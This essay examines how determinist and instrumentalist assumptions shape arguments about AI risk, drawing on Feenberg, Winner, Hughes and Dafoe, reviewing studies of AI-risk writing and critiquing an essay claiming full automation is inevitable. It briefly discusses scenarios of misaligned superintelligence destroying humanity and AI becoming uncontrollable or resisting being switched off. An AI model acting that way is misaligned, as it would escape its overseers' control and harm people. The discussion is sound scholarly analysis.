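# Technological determinism and instrumentalism in arguments about AI risk

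## Determinism and instrumentalism as views of technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely on its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Instrumentalism is the view that a technology is a neutral means, so its good and bad effects come from the people who use it. Both views are much older than computers, and philosophers, historians and scholars of science and technology studies (the field that examines how science, machines and societies affect one another) have argued over them for decades. Both now appear, usually unstated, in arguments about the risks of AI.

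The claim "Advanced AI is coming, and society will have to adapt" is determinist. Someone who makes it assumes that no one's decision could stop or redirect AI's arrival, and that the technology will determine how society changes. The claim "AI is only a tool, and the danger is the people who misuse it" is instrumentalist. Someone who makes it assumes that the same system would do no harm in better hands, and that its design has little to do with the harm. Either claim could be true of one AI system and false of another. The determinist claim leads towards adapting to AI and the instrumentalist claim towards policing its users, but in both cases the conclusion rests mostly on what the speaker has already assumed.

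### The claims inside each view

Determinism consists of two claims, which van de Poel separates in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*. The autonomy claim is that people's choices have little influence on which technologies they build, and in what order. The effects claim is that once a technology exists, its social effects follow mainly from its properties. A person can hold one claim without the other. Van de Poel collects everyday phrases that express these claims: progress is inevitable, the genie will not go back into the bottle, we will need to adapt to new realities. Each claim has a hard version, in which choice makes no difference, and softer versions, in which it makes less difference than people suppose.

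*What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (Feenberg, 2003), a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, treats the autonomy of technology as a question of whether human beings are free to decide how it will develop. Machines therefore don't have to build themselves for technology to be autonomous. A technology that thousands of engineers work on still counts as autonomous if all they do is take the next step that the state of the art presents.

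The effects claim is most persuasive when it comes with a mechanism. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, retells a famous example from the medievalist Lynn White. Farmers moving into northern Europe met heavy, wet soil that the light Mediterranean plough could not work. The heavy plough that replaced it needed eight oxen. Few peasants owned that many, so they pooled their animals, merged their holdings into large open fields and let a village council decide when to plough and plant. On White's account, the medieval manor grew out of that arrangement. Hughes considers White a subtle determinist and notes that historians and archaeologists have found many exceptions to the pattern.

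An argument can rely on one of the two claims without a strong version of the other. In October 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture on AI and jobs, which Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises for describing AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. Sanders did treat the arrival of AI as settled, but also proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care. These proposals make sense only if AI's effects are still undecided, so Sanders combined the autonomy claim with a weak effects claim. The environmentalist Denis Hayes argued that relying on nuclear power must push a society towards authoritarianism, and that society should therefore choose solar energy instead. His argument needed a strong effects claim, but his advice would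 have been pointless if the autonomy claim were true, because society could not have made that choice.

Instrumentalism rests on the neutrality claim that a technology is neutral among the uses people find for it. Feenberg illustrates it with the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." A gun can be used to rob a bank or to enforce the law, and on this view the moral difference depends entirely on the user. The neutrality claim conflicts with a strong effects claim, since the consequences cannot come mainly from the technology and also mainly from its user. It is compatible with the autonomy claim, since a person can believe that companies will build powerful AI whatever governments do and also that the results will depend on who uses it. So it would be a mistake to sort people into determinists and instrumentalists and infer the rest of their views from the label.

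### Feenberg's table

Feenberg classifies views of technology by whether they treat it as autonomous or controlled by humans, and as neutral or value-laden. A technology is value-laden if its design favours some purposes or social arrangements over others, whoever uses it.

| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism: technology advances by its own laws and serves needs that all people share | Instrumentalism: technology is a tool for whatever ends people choose |
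| **Value-laden** | Substantivism: technology brings its own way of life and displaces others | Critical theory: people can choose among designs that support different ways of life |

The top left box treats technology as neutral even though it remakes society. Feenberg has in mind Marx and the modernisation theorists of the post-war decades, who thought that technology served universal needs such as food and shelter. In this view, technology extends human abilities, as cars extend the feet and computers extend the brain. It changes society a great deal without favouring any particular idea of the good life, and the result is progress. Substantivists, of whom the German philosopher Martin Heidegger is the best known, agree that people do not control technology's development but deny that it is neutral. Feenberg explains the difference by comparing money with religion. Money seems to fit any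 way of life, while a religion commits its followers to one and excludes others. For substantivists, adopting modern technology is more like converting to a religion than buying something. Van de Poel's two-part definition covers both views in the left-hand column, the optimistic one and the pessimistic one.

Feenberg uses Japan after 1868 as a rough test of these views. The Meiji state imported Western technology on the instrumentalist theory that foreign means would serve Japanese ends. The technology soon appeared to erode the values it was supposed to protect, as a determinist would have expected. Feenberg does not decide between the two views, because people still dispute how distinctive Japan has remained.

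The bottom right box is Feenberg's own position, which includes his reply to the slogan about guns. A country that supplies its people with guns is a different social world from one that disarms them, and a legislature can choose between the two. Feenberg calls this a choice at a higher level than the one the instrumentalist notices. The slogan can still describe a single shooting, in which a person fires a gun that is already there, but it leaves out the earlier decision about how widely guns are available.

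The critical theorist still has to show that people can make such choices about technology in general, and Feenberg offers less support for this. He points to communities that mobilised against nuclear plants, and to email, which skilled users introduced although the designers of the Internet had not planned for it. He himself calls the wider hope for democratic control "problematic". His examples refute the strongest version of the claim that technology is autonomous, but they leave open how much choice people have, and most arguments about AI depend on that question.

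### Winner's bridges

The best-known attack on the neutrality claim is the political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which argued that a device can settle a political question before anyone uses it. His leading example was some two hundred low overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, New York, a few with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses directed the building of New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses specified low bridges to keep out twelve-foot buses and the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on them, while white families with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. If the story is right, the bridges were discriminatory regardless of who drove under them or what those drivers intended.

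*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) casts doubt on the story. It traces the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on two conversations, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with a regional planner who described measuring the bridges almost half a century after the event. Joerges also found that the parkways were never the only way to the shore. A railway had run on Long Island since 1877, and a dense network of ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Most seriously for the story, American park authorities kept buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles off parkways in general, with one apparent exception near Washington. Moses could therefore hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, and higher bridges would not have let them through.

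Later measurements partly support Caro. *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017), by the planning historian Thomas Campanella, compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the period. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the comparison covered 20 structures on each side and that Moses's were substantially lower. According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, they averaged 107.6 inches eastbound, about nine feet, and four were under eight feet. Campanella also confirmed that all the early American parkways excluded buses, for reasons unrelated to race. The low clearances make Shapiro's story about Moses's motive somewhat more believable, but they don't support the claim about the bridges' effects, because buses were already banned from the parkways.

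Joerges argued from this that the power people attribute to built things lies in the rules about who may use them, and only rarely in their physical form. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), he added that he had never aimed to disprove Winner's account of Moses. His general argument fits the parkways well, but it may fit less well elsewhere, since a council can repeal a rule much faster than anyone can raise two hundred bridges.

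Winner's argument does not depend on Moses, and his less famous examples are better because they show that a technology can be value-laden without anyone intending it. One is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 suited only very large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973 while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner cites two students of the controversy who cleared the inventors of any wish to concentrate the industry. He also discusses buildings and buses that shut out disabled people, which he attributes more to long neglect than to anyone's intention.

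Winner distinguished the decision to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features. Adding electronic sorters to the harvester years after it came into use, for instance, again shifted the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. He thought a society has the most freedom to choose when it first introduces a technology, and that this freedom shrinks as equipment, investment and habit fix the early decisions in place.

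Winner was more cautious about a stronger thesis, that some technologies are political whatever their design. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships impose strict authority on their workers under any social system, because somebody has to coordinate the work. Winner noticed that people who make such claims may mean that a technology requires certain social arrangements to run at all, as Engels thought the mill did. Or they may mean only that it is strongly compatible with those arrangements, as many advocates of solar power say it is with local democracy. Evidence of compatibility is much easier to find, and writers often present it as if it proved a requirement.

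### Bicycles, power stations and momentum

Winner mostly took the machine as given and examined its consequences. Social constructivists instead challenged the autonomy claim. They hold that social groups, interests and interpretations shape what a technology becomes and does. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker took a method that sociologists had developed for studying scientific controversies and applied it to machines, using the bicycle as their case.

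The social construction of technology method begins by identifying the groups for whom an object has meaning. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. Each group saw the bicycle differently, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretative flexibility, and each had its own complaints about it. Manufacturers responded with different designs, and for years nobody could tell which would survive. Eventually the disputes ended and one design became simply "the bicycle", a step Pinch and Bijker call closure.

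The air tyre is a clear example of closure. According to the course notes *The Social Construction*, Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. The cyclists accepted it when it proved to be faster, so the tyre succeeded for a reason Dunlop had not intended.

*The Social Construction of Technology*, by Klein and Kleinman, draws a general principle from cases like this: technical considerations leave room for several designs, so the one that emerges could have been different. Van de Poel objects that the model doesn't treat what is technically feasible at a given time as an independent factor. The tyre example partly supports him, because riders could redefine the problem as one of speed only if the tyre really was faster.

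Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, reached similar conclusions by studying much larger systems, those that supplied cities with electricity. Early in the twentieth century, a few large power stations supplied Chicago cheaply through a single system. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 different types of supply system, running at 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use three kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home. Hughes found no technical cause, since British physics, engineering courses and equipment were comparable with those abroad. The cause was legislation dating from 1882, in which Parliament had kept electricity undertakings within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities, which wanted to be able to regulate them.

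However, physical conditions can also shape a technology, so choice is not the only alternative to determinism. Hughes also describes how Robert Fulton tried to run steamboats of the Hudson type on the Mississippi. Within a few years, broad, shallow boats replaced these deep, narrow ones, using cruder engines that were lighter and could handle muddy water. This happened because of the river's sandbars rather than anyone's values. Showing that a technology did not follow its own internal logic therefore does not show that people could have had whichever version they liked.

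Hughes's idea of technological momentum tries to account for what is right in both views. A young system is fairly easy to redirect. As it grows, owners invest in plant, universities train engineers in its methods, and banks and regulators organise themselves around it, until many people have reasons to keep it on its current course. From outside it then looks autonomous. *Momentum*, an account of Hughes's concept, says that on this view technology is not fate, yet people are plainly not free to make whatever they please. On this theory, the claim that technology is autonomous is nearly false of a new technology and becomes truer as the technology ages, for largely social reasons.

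Van de Poel sets out a problem for anyone who wants to govern a new technology. It is now usually called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily.

### Degree and scale

Because there are so many counterexamples, determinism has a poor reputation among specialists. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, an essay collection to which Hughes contributed, Smith (1994) writes that historians who have looked closely at the origins of technologies generally agree that technologies are social products. The political scientist Allan Dafoe complains in a 2015 article that "technological determinism" is mainly a term critics use to dismiss certain claims, and he thinks the perspective behind it is valuable.

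Dafoe's remedy is to treat determinism as a family of claims that differ in degree. A claim belongs to the family if it puts more weight than its rivals do on technology's autonomous tendencies and on its power to shape society. Determinists then don't have to defend the view that machines are the only cause of anything, and critics have to say how much weight is too much. This definition also places Winner and Hughes closer to the determinists than they are usually thought to be, because both thought that technologies, once entrenched, constrain the people who live with them.

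Dafoe also proposes that constructivists and determinists may each be right at different scales. Constructivists have mostly studied one invention over a few years and found contingency, while determinists have mostly looked at centuries and found patterns. London's electricity supply illustrates how both can be right. Parliament strongly influenced how many frequencies were in use, but London and Chicago both ended up with electric light. Dafoe explains the long-run patterns by arguing that competition selects for technologies that confer power, a view he calls military–economic adaptationism.

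The scale argument is the best defence of determinism, but it is easy to abuse. A determinist faced with a case that doesn't fit can always switch to a longer period or a vaguer description of the technology, until almost nothing would count as evidence against the view. The only way to prevent this is to name the scale in advance. Even then, the scale that suits a historian may be wrong for someone making a decision. A technology that would have arrived within a century anyway may still do far more or far less harm depending on the decade in which it arrives.

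Dafoe's ideas have reached the literature on AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits determinism with drawing attention to hard constraints that will bind future AI systems, such as the physical and energy limits on machines with bodies. It criticizes determinists for understating how institutions, interests and meanings help shape a technology's path. This warning seems fair, but by itself it is not enough to work out how much determinists understate these influences in a given case.

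### Three questions to put to an argument

One can test the autonomy claim by asking, in particular cases, whether different choices would have changed what people built. The answer depends on how specifically one describes what they built. Different laws would have given London a different electricity system, but the city would probably still have had electricity.

A different design would have changed the tomato harvester's effects at least in part, because electronic sorters did change them. Building Moses's bridges taller would have made little or no difference, since park authorities would have turned the buses away anyway.

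The slogan about guns assumes that different users would have changed the effects. This is less clear for the harvester. A cooperative of small growers might have shared one machine, so the harm came partly from who could afford to own it. But the machine's size and price made shared ownership hard to arrange.

If a technology's effects depend on how people use it and not on its design, the neutrality claim holds and it makes sense to concentrate on users. If they depend on design instead, the technology is value-laden, and it makes more sense to address those who build or license it. Sometimes neither use nor design matters much, and then either the substantivists are right about that technology and every version of it would have had the same result, or the cause lies in the rules and incentives around it, as it did on the parkways of Long Island.

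## What studies of AI-risk writing say it assumes

Critics often describe writing about existential risk from AI as technologically determinist. An existential risk is a risk that humans will go extinct or permanently lose control of their future. Most critics support the charge with a few quotations. Two teams of researchers have instead used a set method to compare selected texts and look for what their authors take for granted.

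### Eighty-one papers

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews how academic papers define AI and connect it with existential risk, and how they handle timing, probability and plausibility. It also examines which material, institutional, economic and social conditions the papers discuss on the way to an AI that nobody can control, which is the question that bears on determinism.

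On 27 September 2024, the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large scholarly databases, for publications that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search produced 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. They used the abstracts to select 110 papers for full reading, then dropped 29 that didn't meet their criteria, which left 81. At least two of them read each paper and filled in a coding sheet built around the questions.

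Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed background conditions such as investment, geopolitics, or access to chips and server farms. The papers mostly treated AI as a standalone agent and assumed its abilities would grow steadily. Bareis and colleagues call this a technological determinist worldview. They suspect it arises because the papers are written mostly by computer scientists and engineers, with some analytical philosophers and few social scientists.

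They name three exceptions. Singler examined how stories about an AI apocalypse affect the way people see themselves now. Leggett compared runaway AI with the corporate economy, which in his view already manipulates people to earn a return on capital. Thorstad criticized the idea that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate, arguing that such growth runs into resource shortages and physical limits.

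Thorstad is an odd exception because his bottlenecks include the difficulty of making transistors ever smaller, which doesn't depend on anyone's choices. A determinist could accept everything he wrote about it. The review's last question covers both physical limits and politics, so a paper can do well on it without giving human decisions any role.

Two papers in the corpus that Bareis and colleagues describe as determinist take positions that are not very determinist. According to the review, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that building AI as "language agents" would make a catastrophe much less likely, which means the danger depends on design. The review also describes a paper by Turchin, who thinks the chance of a decisive breakthrough depends heavily on how many researchers work on AI, and so on where people put their effort.

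An author's silence about politics is weak evidence of determinism. An engineer explaining why a training method gives AI systems the wrong goals has little reason to discuss export controls, because the claim is conditional on someone using that method. Silence matters more when an author predicts that something will happen by a certain date. Dung, who has several papers in the corpus, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. This can happen only if investors keep funding the work and no government stops it, so the argument needs a reason to expect both. Bareis and colleagues do not separate conditional claims from forecasts, and their complaint is much stronger against the forecasts.

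*Why do we need social singularity?* distinguishes determinism as a philosophical belief from determinism as a way of constructing scenarios, in which the writer gives most weight to technical momentum. An author who leaves politics out of a forecast is a determinist in method, but may still believe that a treaty could change the outcome.

The choice of papers also limits the finding. Bareis and colleagues included only indexed papers because they expected peer review to have tested the arguments, but they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. A search for articles leaves out Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the forum posts where writers worked out many of the standard arguments, and the reports that AI companies publish about their own models. These omissions could bias the result in either direction, since some of the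 missing works may discuss governments and companies at length, and others may be more fatalistic than peer reviewers would accept. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical voices seem to publish elsewhere.

### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups that agree on very little. *The Problem* (2025), by the long-established Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear existential risk from AI. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the critical scholars, who think that talk of extinction distracts from the surveillance, discrimination and exploited labour that AI already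 involves.

They compared the texts on four dimensions: the future society each one describes, the social order and values it supports, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much human agency it allows. On agency, they asked whether the text presents AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape. They concluded that all three texts present AI's course as fixed, including DAIR's, although DAIR explicitly rejects determinism.

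| Text | Where AI is heading | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Loss of control, then extinction | An international halt, with an "off switch" for AI development |
| Andreessen | Abundance through markets and invention | Regulation and stagnation, which would spoil it |
| DAIR | Deeper inequality | Community control of research, and refusal to build harmful systems |

The right-hand column is a problem for the conclusion. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this when they say that, in the writing they study, the future is predetermined if "left unchecked or unaltered by their prescribed interventions". But nearly everyone who warns of a danger and recommends a remedy thinks this way, and that doesn't make them fatalists. A doctor, for example, may expect an infection to kill a patient who doesn't get antibiotics.

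MIRI rejects the autonomy claim, because it asks governments to stop AI development and thinks they could. But it holds a strong effects claim, that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals its developers did not intend) would destroy humanity no matter who built it. Andreessen also has to reject a strict autonomy claim, since he would have no reason to campaign against regulators if they could not slow technology down. His determinism is mostly about effects, since he believes more technology can solve any material problem.

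DAIR's position is close to the opposite of technological determinism. DAIR expects existing inequalities to shape the technology, which is a pessimistic kind of social constructivism. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this "societal determinism", but they count it as evidence of an assumption that all three groups share. The groups share a belief that things will go badly if the wrong people get their way.

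The design of the study made this result likely. Oldenburg and Papyshev set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", so inevitability was part of the question before they compared the texts. Their question about agency also has two possible answers, inevitable or open, and "inevitable unless" doesn't clearly fit either.

People write manifestos to rally supporters, which leaves little room for probabilities or for the possibility that the problem is manageable. MIRI's staff or Andreessen might state their views more cautiously if questioned. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, and one text is weak evidence of what a whole group thinks. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of AI executives' public statements, found a spectrum of views on whether technology can fix social problems. The executives' positions polarised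 after the release of ChatGPT, and some individuals changed what they said considerably. Their views vary too much for Andreessen to represent them all.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find a subtle determinism in the European Union's AI Act, because it sorts systems into risk categories in advance, as though the risks would not change. This criticism may be fair, but it concerns lawmakers' confidence in their own foresight rather than determinism, since lawmakers who regulate a technology presumably think that regulation can affect it.

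### Inevitability as a premise of policy

The essayists make a different and, in one respect, better complaint. They are more concerned with what happens once policy starts from a forecast than with what risk writers believe about technology.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object that accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities, "assume technology ever progresses inevitably". They argue that policymakers treat a guess that AGI will probably exist as a certainty and plan around it, when AGI is one of several possible outcomes that a government might promote or avoid. The public then debates only how to make superintelligence safe, on the assumption that it is coming, and no longer debates which AI systems it wants and who should build them.

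Someone who gives AGI a 60 per cent chance under current policies, and then advises governments as if the chance were 100 per cent under any policy, has assumed, without saying so, that technology is autonomous. This mistake is easy to make, but the examples that Müller and Spielkamp offer don't clearly show anyone making it. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that his company is confident it knows how to build AGI, but knowing how to build something doesn't commit anyone to building it. They also quote MacAskill and Moorhouse, who write that the cognitive labour available from AI models grows more than twentyfold a year, and that present trends would have to nearly stop for business to go on as usual. A forecast like this could prove correct even if technology isn't autonomous, because the trends consist of people deciding to spend money.

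Their least convincing example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which they cite in a footnote as a case of pessimistic determinism. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, was calling for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. He may have been wrong about the danger, but he would not have asked people to stop AI development if he thought they had no choice about it.

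In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan attributes the sense that the future is fixed to a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Executives predict AGI within five to twenty years, which is close enough to justify enormous investment but too distant for anyone to hold them to account. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research lose funding. The prediction then seems more plausible, partly because people acted on it. O'Sullivan argues that once the public accepts that AGI is inevitable, people stop asking whether anyone should build it.

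Oldenburg and Papyshev support part of this account by citing Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), who examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that such strategies lock governments in, because investments require returns and promises have to be kept.

O'Sullivan's mechanism is plausible and closely resembles Hughes's idea of momentum. But momentum makes a technology hard to redirect even when the momentum has social causes, so he has not shown that AI is now easy to redirect.

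O'Sullivan is also sure that AI companies warn of catastrophe because it makes them look indispensable and deflects oversight. That may be true of some executives, but it is a poor explanation for MIRI, which sells no AI and wants the companies stopped. A self-interested warning can also still be correct. O'Sullivan's own position is closer to the views he criticizes than his tone suggests. He grants that further technological change is inevitable and only its direction is open, and he proposes, among other things, international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI research.

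### Likely arrival, open character

If O'Sullivan can combine a little determinism with a belief in choice, so can the risk writers he criticises. A common objection is that these writers are muddled when they call superintelligence likely, which sounds determinist, and then say that society can shape it, which sounds constructivist.

"Likely" does not mean "inevitable". A forecaster may call superintelligence likely because she expects governments to do nothing to prevent it. Her forecast then includes a prediction about politics, so she can urge governments to prevent superintelligence without contradicting herself.

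The combination can be consistent even for someone who thinks no policy would prevent superintelligence, because *arrival* and *character* are separate matters, as they were for London's electricity supply. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives whatever governments do, and a 50 per cent chance that, if it arrives, it proves disastrous if they do nothing. The risk of disaster is then 45 per cent. If safety research and regulation could reduce the second figure to 20 per cent, the risk would fall to 18 per cent, even though policy had no governance leverage over arrival.

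*12 theses on ea*, by a former staff member of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that effective altruists, whose movement has funded much work on AI risk, commonly hold a weak determinism, in which each invention becomes available once people have put enough time and resources into the ones before it. It says they hope that people can still make sure the minds they "inevitably build" are safe. The evidence offered for the weak determinism is that inventors have often arrived at the same thing independently. This is some evidence that a technology will arrive, but much weaker evidence about what it will be like.

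According to the same thesis, the hope would fail if a stronger determinism were true. The minds that spread would then be whichever are easiest to build or maintain, whatever anyone did. Steering AI would be pointless, and altruists would do better to give their money to people who need it now.

A writer can also treat AI's character as fixed but its arrival as open, as MIRI comes close to doing. Some researchers show signs of this pattern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who thought we should never build it averaged 1.8. Only about a tenth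 of those Field contacted replied, and people who want AGI never to be built may not believe that anyone could enforce this. Still, "uncontrollable" here describes the machine and not the course of technology, so critics who conflate the two will overcount determinists.

Some arguments that AI's arrival is unstoppable but its character is open to choice are muddled, usually because the reason given for the first claim would also rule out the second. Someone who says that no company can wait six months has to explain how the same company can spend six months on safety testing. The testing might pay for itself by making the product more reliable, or a regulator might impose it on every competitor at once. But a regulator with that much power could probably impose a delay too, in which case AI's arrival is not as unstoppable as claimed.

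The other fault is the familiar one of switching scale. A writer argues that somebody will build very capable AI sometime this century, then uses that claim to dismiss a proposal about what one company builds in the next two years.

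## The argument that full automation is inevitable

Most writers on AI risk leave the autonomy claim unstated, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend it openly in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company that trains AI agents to write software and aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. On their account, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now.

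Their argument has seven steps:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, and often several people make it independently.
3. Civilisations that have had no contact arrive at the same basic technologies.
4. Societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but they fail to stop one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
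5. AI that replaces workers has such an advantage over AI that only assists them.
6. Someone will therefore build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.
7. Full automation would be good, so people should hasten it.

### Simultaneous discovery

Some inventions depend on others, which limits the order in which people can make them but usually leaves several orders possible. If two inventions both need electricity and neither needs the other, either can come first. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, gives the example of computer security, where nothing requires attack tools to come before defence tools. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to keep people economically useful, so he, like Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the debate.

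Step 2 requires an explanation of why people make what has become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, working separately in Britain and Germany, both had jet engines running by the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who considered multiple discovery the normal pattern in science and thought that only discoveries made once needed a special explanation.

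These cases are good evidence that inventions don't depend much on particular inventors. If Hall had died in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But the cases are much weaker evidence about what happens when a whole society chooses differently. Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry, and both could get electric current and expect to sell the metal. Whittle and von Ohain lived in countries that were building up their air forces. Both inventors in each pair worked where there was demand for the invention, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without that demand.

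A list of multiple discoveries also contains only things that somebody discovered. Nobody can list the inventions that were possible in 1886 but no one attempted, and those are the cases that would count against the theory.

The essay's AI example has a similar weakness, because it can't separate technical possibility from funding. Barnett and colleagues use the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, to infer that enough computing power for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. But Nvidia's revenue is what its customers chose to spend, so the computing power was itself partly the result of investment decisions.

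Drago lists some other decisions. Google published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Donors gave OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a non-profit, expecting no return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. That is a guess, and a rival might have taken any of these steps a year or two later, much as Héroult could have replaced Hall. But his examples make it plausible that early funders can change when a technology arrives.

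He also argues that so few people can advance AI that their individual choices matter, and points out that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars. Mechanize has since become an example itself. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google was in talks with the company in August 2026 over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Such prices suggest that companies think a few people can put them ahead of their rivals. But the field as a whole might move just as fast without those people, because a company in a race pays for its position relative to the others.

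### Aztecs and Spaniards

Step 3 partly answers the objection about shared demand, because the Aztecs and the Spaniards had no markets or laboratories in common. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, a concept of zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

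Drago responds with the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago disagrees, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

Even if he is right about the animals, the wheel is a poor example of steering, because there is no sign that anyone in Mesoamerica considered the cart and decided against it. A useful technology can evidently go unused for centuries, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that all societies follow one sequence. But people have no more control over technology if it depends on accidents than if it follows laws.

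The more serious problem with step 3 is its scale. Barnett and colleagues count writing as one technology, whether people wrote on clay, papyrus, bamboo or bark, and they allow thousands of years for it to appear. On that scale a delay of several centuries still counts as convergence, and Drago complains that the determinist can always ask for more time. Even with a time limit, the history of ancient states would do little to show whether companies will automate most jobs by 2040 or by 2140.

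### Bans and substitutes

Step 4 explains why the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations while several countries built nuclear weapons. Coal and gas can replace nuclear power, but nuclear weapons have no conventional substitute. Barnett and colleagues also give three examples of restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, but Protestantism still grew. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the Internet.

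In all three cases the technology already existed and the government was trying to control who had it. That is probably harder than declining to pay for something nobody has built yet. The printing example is especially weak, because the monarchs licensed presses rather than trying to do without them, and the growth of Protestantism is an effect of printing. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, since governments paid to develop them from nothing.

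The essay accepts that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but replies that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. By this point the essay is claiming only that technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage are unstoppable, which is narrower than the claim in step 2 that technologies in general appear soon after they become possible.

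Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any technology that people give up can be reclassified as not decisive. He is right about the essay's historical cases, which Barnett and colleagues sorted after they knew how each had ended. The objection is weaker for AI, which they classify as decisive in advance. If governments prevented full automation for a century after it became feasible, that would be strong evidence against their theory.

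Whether a technology has a substitute can also depend on earlier decisions. Drago points out that renewable energy was uneconomic for a long time, but that governments subsidised it and it now competes with fossil fuels on cost. Fossil fuels would have looked irreplaceable before the subsidies. A government that wanted to avoid some kind of AI could likewise pay for an alternative first, though nobody knows whether a good enough alternative is possible.

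Step 4 also assumes that governments will be no better at acting together than they were in the past. That could well be true, but it is a forecast about politics and doesn't follow from how inventions depend on one another.

### From likely to inevitable

Barnett and colleagues illustrate step 5 with room cleaning. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once and needs no cleaners. They think the same is true of virtually every job.

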